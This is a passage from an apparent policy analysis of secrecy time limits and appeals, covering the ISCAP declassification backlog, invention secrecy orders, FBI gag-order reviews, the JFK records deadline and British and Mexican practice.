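2. By August 14, they notify the agency and ask for everything they need to process the appeal.
3. Within 60 days of that notice, or by October 13 at the latest, the agency sends the material. If anything is missing, it must explain why and say when it will arrive.
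4. The staff prepare the case for one of the panel's monthly meetings.
5. The members vote to declassify the record, declassify part of it or uphold the agency's decision.
6. The staff send the result to the historian and the agency, and post any newly declassified documents online.

The panel could have the historian's file within three months of the appeal. But it has no deadline for voting, and it doesn't take cases in the order they arrive. LLRX's *Unlocking History*, a 2024 article in an online journal about legal research, explains that the panel weighs several factors when choosing its next cases. The historian therefore has little idea whether to expect an answer in 2028 or 2045.

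Cases also stall before the panel can vote. In the panel's 2024 log, 400 appeals were waiting for agencies to send the records, and 290 of those dated from before 2018. The 60-day limit should make such delays easier to see but may not shorten them much, because an agency can comply by sending an explanation and a later date, and the procedures set no penalty for missing that date.

An appeal over papers from the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library shows how long the whole process can take. The papers concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the government had kept them entirely secret. The appeal's number, 2014-030, suggests that it reached the panel in 2014. The panel declassified every page in fiscal 2024, about ten years later, when the papers were more than 60 years old.

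Anyone can read the documents the panel releases. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Decisions* is an online collection of documents from cases decided since fiscal 2012.

### How often the panel overrules agencies

From its first decisions in 1996 through fiscal 2015, ISCAP reviewed more than 2,400 documents. It released more information from over 1,800 of them, including 694 it declassified in full, according to Unredacted. The results for fiscal 2024 were similar, but the panel released a larger share of documents in full.

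| Result | Documents, 1996 to fiscal 2015 | Documents, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified in full | 694 (about 29%) | 20 (61%) |
| Declassified in part | About 1,100 (46%) | 6 (18%) |
| Nothing more released | About 600 (25%) | 7 (21%) |

The 2024 column covers only 33 documents, so a few different votes would have changed the percentages noticeably. The 20 documents that the panel fully declassified had 140 pages in total, while the six it declassified in part had 258. More than half the pages therefore belonged to documents that still contain secrets, and the figures don't show whether those secrets are single names or whole chapters.

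Some of the panel's reversals involved important history. In 1998 it released in full a September 1964 memo from McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, to President Lyndon Johnson about authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in an emergency. Defense agencies had withheld the memo's substance. The National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) compares the CIA's and the panel's releases of the same page from an official study of why American intelligence failed before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The Archive saw a pattern of CIA overclassification in the panel's decisions of that period.

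The panel can't always get a record released. ISCAP rules on whether information should stay classified, but its ruling doesn't override a separate law that forbids publication. The National Security Archive described a CIA history that ISCAP was unable to release, and blamed both legal obstacles and overly strict secrecy standards.

### Why the panel disagrees with its own members

The panel is made up largely of security agencies, yet it often overrules them. One reason is that its members have different incentives from the agency whose record they are reading. A State Department official voting on an Air Force document has less reason to fear blame for releasing it or to worry about embarrassing colleagues. The official may also know that another agency published the same fact years ago.

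The panel's cases are also far from typical, because requesters tend to appeal refusals they think are wrong, and many know the subject well enough to guess correctly. Suppose an agency refuses to release 1,000 documents and is wrong about 100 of them. Requesters appeal 40 of the refusals, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the panel decides every case correctly. It will overrule the agency in 75 percent of the appeals, even though only 10 percent of the agency's refusals were wrong.

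The long wait also raises the reversal rate. If an agency was right to withhold a document in 2014, the panel may still be right to release it in 2024 because the informant has died or the foreign government has opened its own files. It would be unfair to count that release as an agency error.

In *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, Aftergood (2009) concluded from the panel's record that routine classification decisions are often poor, and that people outside the originating agency should have more power to declassify. The evidence for giving outsiders more power is stronger, because the panel has repeatedly read the same pages as the agency, applied the same order and found more that the public could safely see. But its record doesn't show how often agencies are wrong about the millions of pages that nobody appeals.

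Many mistakes can go uncorrected even when the overall error rate is small. In the example above, nobody appealed 70 of the agency's 100 wrong refusals, so those documents stayed secret.

### Fourteen decisions a year

ISCAP decided 14 appeals in fiscal 2024, covering 436 pages. The Information Security Oversight Office described this number of decisions as comparable to previous years. However, the panel reviewed 33 documents in fiscal 2024, compared with an average of about 120 a year through fiscal 2015.

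During fiscal 2024 the panel received 34 new appeals from requesters. It also closed 44 without a ruling, either because they didn't meet its requirements or because the requester had withdrawn them. The backlog therefore fell by 24:

14 decided + 44 closed − 34 received = 24

At 14 decisions a year, the panel would need about 86 years to decide 1,200 appeals, even if nobody filed another one. If the backlog kept shrinking by 24 a year, it would disappear in 50 years. But that rate overstates the panel's capacity, because three quarters of the cases it removed from the backlog were closed without a decision. Without those closures, the backlog would have grown by 20.

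A new requester wouldn't necessarily wait 50 years, since the panel can reach their appeal before clearing those filed later. If the panel took cases strictly in order and continued to remove 58 a year, it would reach a new appeal after about 21 years.

The backlog also affects requests that never reach the panel. An agency reviewer who withholds too much faces little risk that ISCAP will correct the decision while the reviewer still works at the agency. A requester who knows how long the panel takes may accept a bad refusal instead of appealing.

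Staffing is part of the problem. Only people with clearances can work on the records, and only in secure rooms, which many offices closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Unredacted argued that more staff could cut the wait from six years or longer to two or three. Its author filed two appeals for Navy documents in 2010, got decisions in late 2016, and expected newer cases to take far longer. In August 2026, ISOO still put the backlog at more than 1,200.

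### What the panel decided in 2026

The panel seems to have worked somewhat faster in 2026. ISOO's announcements from January to September cover at least 20 appeals. Fifteen led to the release of documents, in whole or in part, and the panel upheld the agency's position in the other five. Even at 20 decisions a year, the panel would need 60 years to decide 1,200 appeals.

Ten of the 20 appeals have numbers from 2015 or earlier. The oldest, 2008-026, produced 38 documents from the files of Louis Nichols, an assistant director of the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover. The table lists some of the other results ISOO announced.

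| Appeal | Record | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012-003 | Translation of a 1977 Soviet military directive | Released |
| 2013-004 | CIA's refusal to say whether it had certain records | Upheld |
| 2014-107 | Memo of a discussion about Laos with President Eisenhower | Released |
| 2015-007 | Intelligence predictions about Iraq's weapons programs before American air strikes in 1998 | Released in part |
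| 2019-049 | A general's testimony to a Senate subcommittee about the invasion of Grenada | Released |

The Soviet directive was nearly 50 years old, and the Soviet Union had been gone for more than 30 years. That makes a wait of about 14 years for a decision hard to defend. It doesn't prove that the secrecy was pointless, because releasing a stolen document can still expose how a spy got it.

Some of the remaining secrets concern places the public has long known about. In March the panel released parts of a document on sites that officials surveyed for Project Greek Island, according to ISOO's *ISCAP Appeal 2019-056*. The project was a bunker for Congress under a West Virginia hotel, and a newspaper revealed it in 1992. The panel kept other parts classified, which could be reasonable if, for example, they described a different site that the government still uses.

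Only two of the 20 appeals have case numbers from after 2019, and both concern the September 11 records that the National Security Council told the panel to review. A well-connected requester asking about a famous subject can therefore get a decision in about four years, while someone asking about Laos may wait twelve years.

### A few people file most of the appeals

Three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals pending in 2024, or 69 percent, according to LLRX. Allan Johnson, a historian and retired Air Force officer, had filed 424, William Burr of the National Security Archive 269, and the historian Peter Pesavento 127.

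Most people who use the panel can wait for a decision. A historian working on a long project can file hundreds of appeals and write about something else in the meantime, but a journalist with a deadline can't. Experienced researchers also know how to identify a record precisely enough for an agency to find it. Their work benefits everyone who later reads the documents, but it makes the panel's cases reflect a few people's interests. LLRX points out that this also narrows the range of secrecy questions the panel answers.

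Limiting how many appeals each person files would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Unredacted, whose author admits to having added to the backlog, advises requesters to set priorities and not to appeal over a few missing sentences. But even if the three most frequent users withdrew every appeal, the panel would still need about 27 years to decide the remaining 375 at 14 a year. A strict limit would also punish people for agencies' delays, since they filed many of their appeals only because an agency never answered.

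LLRX suggests giving agencies two years instead of one before a requester can go directly to the panel, because one year often isn't enough for a proper review. That would shorten the panel's list of cases, but many requesters would just wait at the agency instead of at the panel.

### Sending cases back to agencies

The August 2026 procedures also let the panel vote to remand, or send back, cases that reached it because an agency missed a deadline. These cases make up more than half of the total. The procedures give an extra year to agencies that never made a first decision and an extra 180 days to those that never answered an internal appeal.

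The strongest argument for remand is that the panel can't do all this work itself. At its 2024 pace, it would need more than 40 years to decide 600 cases, so another year at the agency is a small delay. The agencies also have more reviewers and already hold the records. If the panel sent back 600 cases, the agencies answered half of them in time, and half of those requesters were satisfied, that would settle 150 appeals, more than the panel decides in ten years.

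But the agencies have already missed one deadline, and the procedures don't set a consequence for missing another. In some cases, sending the case back adds little except a new deadline, because the agency must keep working on an internal appeal even after the requester has gone to ISCAP. A notice from 2013 already required this.

Remand can also send a requester back to an earlier stage. Suppose a historian appealed to the panel in 2020 because the Air Force had missed its one-year deadline for answering her request. If the panel returns the case in January 2027, the Air Force could refuse the request in early 2028, more than eight years after she made it. She might then have to appeal within the Air Force and wait up to another 180 days before the panel could consider the refusal.

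Remanded cases stay on the panel's list, marked as returned for expedited review, and the staff are supposed to track them. This protects requesters from having their appeals dropped without notice. But because remanded cases stay on the list, the total number of pending appeals doesn't show whether remand is working. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many cases the panel sent back, how many the agencies decided on time, and how many requesters returned to the panel still dissatisfied.

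A rule for a second missed deadline would make remand much more useful. Under Obama's order, an agency that misses its one-year deadline for a referral already loses the right to withhold. Applying this strict rule to appeals would give agencies a strong reason to answer, but it could also release an informant's name from a file that nobody had read. A safer rule would put the case on the agenda of the panel's next monthly meeting and require the agency to defend the secrecy there. The panel would need more capacity to do this if hundreds of cases came back at once.

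### Using one decision for many cases

ISCAP could also clear cases faster by grouping them. Its staff will now regularly look for appeals that raise the same issue, so that one ruling on a category of information can settle several at once. If each of 14 decisions a year settled ten appeals, and the numbers of new and closed cases stayed the same, the backlog would disappear in about eight years instead of 50.

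Whether ten is realistic depends on how similar the appeals are. If the panel decided, for instance, that the former location of a certain kind of radar is no longer secret, that might settle dozens of requests for old Air Force reports, though someone would still have to check each report for other secrets. Grouping appeals would help much less with intelligence reports where the danger comes from a detail about one source.

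A ruling can also prevent appeals if agencies apply it to later requests. The panel's founders hoped for this, and in 1999 Roslyn Mazer, then the panel's chair, said its decisions could "affect the declassification of many thousands of documents beyond what it sees". But Obama's order requires agencies only to "consider" the panel's decisions when they review other records. Unredacted found little sign that the CIA or the Defense Department had changed its habits, and LLRX compared the panel to an appeals court that lower courts largely ignore.

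Under the firmer 2026 procedures, the panel's decisions set precedents. Agencies must update their guides to match, apply the decisions to new requests, and tell the panel about other pending cases that a release might affect. Requesters can cite an earlier decision that supports their case. ISOO plans to ask agencies to confirm the changes to their guides and to have its own inspectors check them.

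These requirements could matter more than the extra deadlines, because a corrected guide affects every reviewer who uses it. But the procedures set no time limit for agencies to make the changes. Many guides have old approval dates and ISOO inspects few of them, so an agency could put off an unwelcome change for years before anyone noticed.

Agencies also need to know why the panel ruled as it did. In 2024, LLRX complained that ISCAP published no real written opinions. A posted document shows which sentences the panel released, but a reviewer may not be able to tell why. The panel may have released them because they were old, because the facts were already public, or because the agency had never shown that release was likely to cause harm. Each reason would apply to a different set of records. ISOO has promised that rulings will give agencies thorough directions for changing their guides,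 which would help if the directions include the reasons and are public.

Precedents can also extend secrecy, because agencies can cite a decision upholding classification when they refuse similar requests. Requesters especially need to see the panel's reasoning in those cases, because they can't read the withheld record and have no other way to tell whether their own case is different.

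## Secrecy orders that need renewal and deadlines fixed by statute

Information under appeal at ISCAP stays secret while the requester waits for a decision. Congress has sometimes reversed this default, so that secrecy ends unless an official extends it. It did so in 1951 for patent applications and in 1992 for records of President John F. Kennedy's assassination. In 2015 it also ordered the FBI to keep reviewing its gag orders on companies. Officials have usually extended the secrecy.

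### One-year orders on inventions

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a time in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop that publication. Unlike Obama's order, it covers people with no government contract or security clearance, so it is one of the few American models for restricting knowledge that a private person produces.

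Suppose an engineer with no government ties applies for a patent on a quieter ship's propeller. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, her application could go through these steps:

1. The Patent Office screens the application. If publication might harm national security, it shows the application to defense agencies.
2. If an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order.
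3. The engineer can't publish the invention or describe it to anyone who didn't already know about it, and the Patent Office can't grant the patent. Breaking the order can mean two years in prison.
4. After a year at most, the order lapses unless the agency tells the Patent Office it has made "an affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. It can renew the order any number of times.

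The engineer may never learn what alarmed the Navy. According to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, the lists of technologies that screeners look for are secret, and the latest one the public can read, which includes inflatable boats and solar generators, dates from 1971.

The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, part of its manual, describes a general order that forbids telling anyone about the invention without written consent, though it often comes with a permit that loosens this rule. A milder order, for export-controlled technology, leaves the applicant fairly free to use the invention and to seek patents in certain allied countries.

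If an order lapses, the invention may still be secret, because any classified or nuclear information in the application stays restricted until the proper officials declassify it. An expiry date on one restriction therefore doesn't release information that another restriction also covers.

### How many orders end each year

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the Patent Office's counts through fiscal 2024. The fiscal 2025 figures come from a less authoritative web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, which is dated 2024 but has evidently been updated since. Its figures still fit the earlier totals exactly.

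| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end | Share of existing orders rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |
| 2025 | 102 | 30 | 6,543 | 0.46% |

The last column shows the orders rescinded each year as a percentage of those in force when the year began. For fiscal 2025 that is 30 ÷ 6,471, or 0.46 percent. The average over the six years was about 0.3 percent a year, or one order in 330. If that rate never changed, half of today's orders would still be in force after about 230 years.

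Each year's total equals the previous year's total plus new orders minus rescinded ones, so the table isn't missing a large group of orders that lapsed without being rescinded.

Few of these orders apply to private inventors like the engineer. Nestor calculates that private inventors received an average of 15 new orders a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, and none of the 356 went to a private inventor.

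### Is renewal a decision or a habit?

A high renewal rate doesn't prove that agencies renew orders without reviewing them. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors, and much of it may still be sensitive. Many also follow from an earlier decision to classify the invention. If an official has decided that a design should stay classified for 25 years, there is little to reconsider after one year. In 1980 the military's patent board was preparing to say that agencies renew an order every year while any part of the application remains classified.

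But military technology does go out of date. If a typical invention stayed sensitive for 30 years, roughly 200 of 6,000 orders would end each year. Since fiscal 2020, an average of about 18 have ended each year.

The 27 years when secrecy orders did not need annual renewal provide a better test. The act suspends renewal during a national emergency and for six months afterwards, and the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 lasted until September 1978. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) called this a stopgap that had let secrecy orders become "semipermanent".

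Yet orders seem to have ended more often in those years than they do now. The committee reported an average of about 300 new orders a year, while the total in force stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for two decades. About 300 orders must therefore have ended each year, or 6 to 7 percent of the total, which is about twenty times the recent rate. The estimate is rough, since the number of new orders varied and many early ones covered wartime inventions that soon became obsolete. Still, it suggests that a renewal rule matters less than whether anyone at the agency wants to clear out old orders.

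When the emergency ended, agencies had six months to decide which orders to keep, and they renewed 3,300. The total had not previously fallen below about 4,100, so about 800 or more orders probably ended around that time. Reviewing every order at once, with Congress watching, seems to have ended more of them than the routine annual reviews do today.

The committee also found that ending an order was harder than starting one. Any one of the three armed services could ask for an order, but all three had to agree to lift it. The board's chairman said that orders on two especially sensitive applications, which even security-cleared patent examiners could not read, were renewed automatically, without review.

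Orders could also stay in force after the information they covered was declassified. In 1970 the Air Force declassified a contractor's radar-absorbing tiles, partly because destroying 27,000 pounds of classified scrap would have cost about $650,000. The secrecy order on the patent application remained in force until February 1975.

On this evidence, annual renewal looks mostly routine. The agency that wants secrecy has to send a notice every year, but it doesn't have to give the inventor a reason or persuade anyone outside the agency. The committee wanted the Patent Office to report the age of every order more than ten years old, which would help outsiders judge whether agencies are reconsidering them, but the public counts still don't include ages.

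### Appeals and compensation for inventors

The engineer can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the Office forwards her petition to the defense agency for a decision, according to the USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the agency refuses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

When the House committee investigated, the Patent Office had records of only three such appeals since 1958, and in each case the order ended before the secretary ruled. Appealing may have worked for those three inventors, but it produced no decision that anyone else could cite.

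Publicity also got orders lifted. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had invented. His chancellor protested, newspapers covered the story, and the government lifted the order in June. Around the same time, the National Security Agency obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler. That order ended in October, after one of the inventors, Carl Nicolai, accused the agency of trying to limit Americans' privacy. Both orders ended before their first renewal was due.

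The act also gives inventors a right to compensation, which could discourage agencies from keeping orders they don't need. Inventors can claim it once the Patent Office finds that it would grant the patent if not for the order. The agency can settle the claim or pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and an inventor who thinks the payment is too low can sue.

Few people have claimed compensation. The Defense Department told the committee that it had received 29 claims since 1945 and denied ten of them outright, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940. Defense agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible customer and hadn't used the invention. An inventor with potential civilian customers must prove how much they would have paid for an invention she wasn't allowed to show them.

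Some large companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for a radar invention, plus later license fees, but its claim covered the government's use of the invention as well as the secrecy. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and Nestor repeats that verdict 45 years later.

### Gag orders on companies

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer information from a bank, internet company or other business without a judge's approval. Nearly every letter comes with a gag order that forbids the business to tell anyone, including the customer, that it received the letter. To impose the gag order, the FBI has to certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomacy.

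Until 2015, the law didn't require the FBI to review a gag order after issuing it. In January 2014, President Obama said that gag orders should end within a fixed time unless the government could show a real need for more secrecy. The Intercept (2015) reported that intelligence officials announced a presumption more than a year later that gag orders would end three years after a full investigation opened or when it closed, whichever came first.

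That June, in the USA Freedom Act, Congress told the FBI to review gags "at appropriate intervals" and end those that the facts no longer supported. The FBI's procedures took effect in February 2016. Its record-keeping system reminds agents to review a gag three years after the investigation begins and again when it closes. The agent is supposed to lift the gag unless one of the original grounds for it still applies.

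Suppose the FBI opens an investigation in March 2020, sends a letter to a bank in 2021 and closes the case in 2025. An agent should review the gag in March 2023 and again in 2025. If the agent keeps it both times, the procedures require no further review, so the bank could have to stay silent forever. Gags from investigations that closed before the procedures took effect get no review.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents companies challenging these gags, sued to find out how the reviews were going. In a letter settling part of the case, Heiman (2019), a Justice Department lawyer, disclosed that the FBI had carried out 11,874 reviews by September 7, 2017. The FBI ended 760 gags, about 6.4 percent of those reviewed, and continued the other 11,114.

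That is much higher than the rate for invention orders, but a gag gets only one or two reviews, while an invention order should get one every year. The reviews also covered few of the gags. EFF estimated that reviews and court cases together had ended about 800, while the FBI had issued around 500,000 letters since 2001. These figures are old, and the FBI may have released more companies from their gags since.

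Some of the gags the FBI kept were probably justified. A suspect who learns that the FBI obtained records from a particular bank may move money or warn others, even years later. But EFF points out that the FBI also uses these letters to rule people out. It is hard to see why a bank must stay silent indefinitely about a customer the FBI has cleared.

### Making the government go to court

A company that doesn't want to wait for a review can challenge the gag or notify the FBI that it wants a judge to decide. The government then has to justify the gag in court, and the company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would be safe.

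A judge can disagree with the agent who imposed the gag. According to EFF, one court found that the FBI hadn't justified silencing the phone company CREDO Mobile, which could identify itself after the government dropped its appeal in November 2016. In September 2015, The Intercept reported that a federal court had fully lifted an FBI gag for the first time in 14 years.

But the company still has to start the process, and most companies have little reason to. A bank gains nothing obvious by paying lawyers so it can tell customers that it gave their records to the FBI. If the judge upholds the gag order, the company may have to bring the matter back to court later.

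Companies also have to know their rights. The 2015 law dropped a rule that had limited recipients to one challenge a year, but the FBI kept sending letters that described the old rule, according to Techdirt's *Internet Archive Calls Out FBI For Using Outdated NSL Boilerplate* (2016). The Internet Archive, a digital library, spotted the mistake in a letter it received and got its gag lifted. The FBI then had to correct thousands of letters, according to the International Business Times' *FBI forced to clarify 'thousands' of ultra-secretive spy orders after legal blunder*.

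In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the gag order system partly because it thought the FBI's new reviews "largely" dealt with the danger of endless gag orders. The Justice Department disclosed how rarely those reviews ended a gag order more than two years after the ruling. A court that relies on a review procedure to justify secrecy should ask for the results of the reviews.

EFF proposed a stronger rule: any gag would expire after two years unless a judge extended it. That would give the FBI a reason to drop gags it no longer cared about, since it would have to file in court to keep each one. But judges would have thousands more cases and might start approving extensions routinely too.

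Even when the FBI lifts the gag on a national security letter, the public may not learn about it. Google and Facebook have routinely published the letters they received, but most other recipients, including banks and credit agencies, have said nothing.

### The Kennedy assassination records

The Kennedy records act had a much narrower subject and a much stronger presumption of release. Congress passed it in 1992, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived suspicions that the government was hiding something. The act required agencies to gather their assassination records into one collection at the National Archives. An independent body, the Assassination Records Review Board, decided which records could temporarily stay secret.

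The board was temporary and closed in 1998. The act required anything still secret to be released in full by October 26, 2017, 25 years after it became law. Only the president could postpone a release, by certifying that it would cause an identifiable harm serious enough to outweigh the public interest.

Most of the collection, which runs to more than five million pages, became public long before the deadline. The National Archives' *Current Status of the JFK Records Collection* describes the vast majority of it as declassified at the outset. Shortly before the deadline, 88 percent of the 268,116 records were open in full, 11 percent were open in part and about 1 percent were still entirely secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection*.

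The deadline itself produced much less. On October 26, 2017, the National Archives (2017) released 2,891 records, but only 53 were completely new to the public, according to the National Coalition for History, citing *The New York Times*. The others had already been released with parts missing. President Trump held back several hundred more for six months after appeals from the CIA and the FBI, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

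Officials said records would stay secret after the six months "only in the rarest cases", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. In April 2018 Trump moved the date to October 2021. Joe Biden postponed the remaining releases in 2021 and again in 2022. In June 2023 he made what he called his final certification and approved plans that tied the release of some remaining secrets to later events, such as a person's death.

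Trump ordered a full release after returning to office in January 2025. On March 18 the National Archives (2025) published more than 80,000 pages in under 24 hours, over seven years after the original deadline. The rushed release exposed the Social Security numbers of living people.

### Why the board achieved more than the deadline

The comparison slightly favors the board over the deadline. The board and the agencies chose first, so they could release the easy records and leave the hardest for 2017. Agencies may also have agreed to some early releases because they knew the deadline would eventually apply to the rest. The board also wasn't responsible for every early release, since agencies opened many records themselves.

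Even so, the board had advantages that a date can't provide. Its members didn't work for the agencies whose secrets they judged, and they could read the records. They worked on one subject, with a clear presumption in favor of release, and had to finish before the board closed. ISCAP's members have other jobs and no deadline for deciding appeals.

Closing the board in 1998 also meant that no independent body had recently read the records when the final deadline arrived 19 years later. The CIA and the FBI could warn the president about specific dangers, but no independent reviewer could tell him if the warnings were exaggerated. A president in that position will usually act cautiously and postpone release. Congress could have reduced the problem by bringing back a small board a year or two before the deadline.

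The deadline was still useful because presidents had to put their names to each delay and reporters knew when to ask about it. Agencies that renew invention secrecy orders get far less attention. But few subjects interest the public as much as a president's murder, so hardly anyone might notice if a similar deadline for old trade records were postponed again.

### Release at a president's discretion

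As the 2025 release shows, a president can quickly end secrecy that a statute has failed to end. The president has constitutional authority to declassify any executive branch document, according to the Congressional Research Service. The director of national intelligence can also declassify intelligence, but is supposed to first consult the head of the agency that produced it.

In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, the acting director, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, as DiMolfetta reported. Someone with that permission could do a lot of good by opening files that have sat in ISCAP's queue for a decade, or by overruling an agency that has kept renewing an exemption out of habit.

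But permission to release documents doesn't limit secrecy, because Pulte doesn't have to release any. Suppose the CIA holds two memos about the same failed operation, one embarrassing to the president's opponents and the other to the president. Pulte could declassify the first and keep the second classified. If both memos had the same expiry date, both would be declassified on that day unless someone extended the classification.

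Broad discretion can also remove the checks that make release safer. If Pulte skips the usual consultation, the agency has no chance to point out a detail that would identify an informant.

Congress has a procedure for releasing classified information at its own discretion. If the Senate intelligence committee votes to disclose such information, it must notify the president, who has five days to object in writing and explain the danger. The full Senate then considers the question in closed session and can release the information despite the objection. The committee can still choose to disclose secrets that are politically convenient, but it has to hear the case against release before the information comes out.

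An outsider, such as a historian who wants an obscure 1964 memo, can't use Pulte's permission to demand an answer and has nowhere to appeal if he ignores the request. An automatic deadline would apply to the memo even if neither Pulte nor the president had ever heard of it.

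## Time limits and appeals outside the United States

Britain, Mexico and Israel also set legal time limits on secrecy. They differ from the United States and from one another in what happens when a limit expires and in who can overrule an official who wants to extend it.

### Britain's 20-year rule

The British deadline is for handing records to the archives, and it doesn't by itself end their secrecy. When a record chosen for permanent preservation reaches 20 years old, the department holding it must transfer it, usually to The National Archives in London, or get permission to keep it.

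Britain has shortened its time limits in stages. The *Public Records Act, 1958* gave departments 30 years to transfer their records. It also gave the public a general right to read transferred records after 50 years, according to The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts*. A 1967 act cut the 50 years to 30, and a 2010 act cut the transfer deadline to 20. To catch up, departments transferred two years' worth of records each year from 2013 to 2022, according to The National Archives' *public records system*. Clinton's order instead set one date for the whole American backlog.

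The Freedom of Information Act now determines what the public can read. Suppose the last paper in a Foreign Office file dates from 2006. In 2026 the department can transfer the file to the National Archives at Kew as open, or as closed if an exemption applies, such as harm to relations with another country. If the file is still Secret or Top Secret, the department has to keep it, because the National Archives doesn't accept records at those levels.

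### Permission to keep a record

Section 3(4) of the 1958 Act lets a department retain a record that it needs for "administrative purposes" or for "any other special reason". The department needs the culture secretary's approval, and an independent advisory council examines the application first. The Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the 18-member council.

Approval normally lasts one to five years for administrative reasons and up to ten for security, according to The National Archives' *Retention* (2016). The department then has to apply again. The guidance sets no limit on the number of renewals and acknowledges that some records are too sensitive for anyone to estimate a release date.

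The council considered 670 retention applications in 2023-24, 1,076 in 2024-25 and 1,132 in 2025-26, according to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). It queried 306 (27 percent) of the 2025-26 applications. Departments withdrew nine of those, the council accepted 201 after a clarification or amendment, and 96 were unresolved. The minister followed the council's advice.

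One application can cover a single file or a long series, so these figures don't show how many records the departments are keeping. Not all of the records are dangerous. Applicants in February 2025 included both the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, and the Tate gallery, according to The National Archives' *Public Minutes of the 14 Feb 2025 Advisory Council Meeting* (2025). Departments often apply because they haven't finished sorting their old files. In 2025 the Foreign Office told the council that it might fail to meet its legal duties on records.

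The most secret files are mostly exempt from this scrutiny. A blanket approval for retention covers the records of the main intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ) and related papers in other departments, and the council doesn't advise on retention under it. The agencies can still release files voluntarily, and MI5 and GCHQ have sent some to the National Archives at Kew.

### The British appeal

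People can still make Freedom of Information requests for records that a British department has retained. The National Archives at Kew lists retained records that are due for permanent preservation in its public catalogue, so a historian can often find out that a file exists, which many American requesters can't do.

If a department refuses the request and confirms its refusal after an internal review, the historian can complain to the Information Commissioner, a regulator outside the department. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal. The process doesn't cover MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the special forces, which are exempt from the Act.

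If the exemption for a closed file already at Kew requires weighing the public interest, as it often does, three council members review the case before any refusal. In 2025-26 these panels considered 680 cases and challenged 68. As a result, six files were opened in full and 13 in part, together under 3 percent of the cases considered. ISCAP's rate is far higher, but it reviews only refusals that someone has contested, while the British panels review refusals before they are issued.

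The British panels are also much faster, routinely finishing within one working day. But a panel considers up to 20 cases at a time, so it may not look at each one very closely.

### Five years at a time in Mexico

Mexico has much shorter limits. Its current transparency law, published in the Diario Oficial de la Federación as *Decreto por el que se expiden la Ley General de Transparencia* (2025), lets an agency "reserve" information for up to five years. The agency can add up to five more only if it shows that the original reason still holds and its own transparency committee agrees.

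Each time, the agency bears the burden of proving that secrecy passes a three-part harm test. Disclosure must pose a real, demonstrable and identifiable risk of significant harm, the risk must outweigh the public interest in disclosure, and secrecy must be the least restrictive way to avoid the harm.

After ten years, the law allows further extensions only for information that could help someone destroy or disable strategic infrastructure and for certain sensitive financial information. The agency must apply to an outside authority at least three months before the period ends. No agency may reserve information about grave human rights violations or proven corruption.

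The five years run from the day an official classifies the document, which usually happens when someone asks for it. A 1990 document that a journalist first requests in 2026 could therefore stay secret until 2036. The British limit runs from the record's creation, so the two limits aren't directly comparable.

Agencies must also publish an index of their reserved files every six months, with each file's name, end date and justification. They can't make the index secret. It helps people find secrets to challenge, but agencies mostly classify files when someone requests them, so the index will mainly list files that someone has already asked for.

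### What happened when Mexico abolished its appeals body

Until 2025, anyone refused information by a Mexican federal agency could appeal to INAI, an independent national institute that could order disclosure. The constitution guaranteed INAI's independence, so abolishing it took a constitutional amendment. The 2025 law then moved appeals against federal agencies to Transparencia para el Pueblo ("Transparency for the People"), a new body within the anti-corruption ministry, and appeals against Congress to Congress's own internal control offices.

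The government defends the change by citing cost and corruption. The ministry says the new body runs on 52 percent of INAI's budget (Canchola, 2026, *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*). President Claudia Sheinbaum has accused INAI of corruption (Martínez, 2026, *INAI no era la mejor institución*). INAI's last president, Adrián Alcalá Méndez, rejected the charge and said INAI was abolished for administrative reasons (Mendoza, 2026, *Adrián Alcalá Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*).

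Requesters now seem to win very rarely. Organizations cited in *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada* (Sustaita, 2026) say that only 2.4 percent of appeals have succeeded since the change. Measuring the drop would require a success rate for INAI that counts appeals in the same way.

Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports that the control offices of Mexico's Congress had not decided any appeals in a citizen's favor by August 2026. It gives the number of appeals as 125 in one place and 275 in another. Even with the lower number, weak appeals are an unlikely explanation. If one appeal in 20 deserved to succeed and the offices judged them all correctly, the chance that all 125 would fail is about one in 600.

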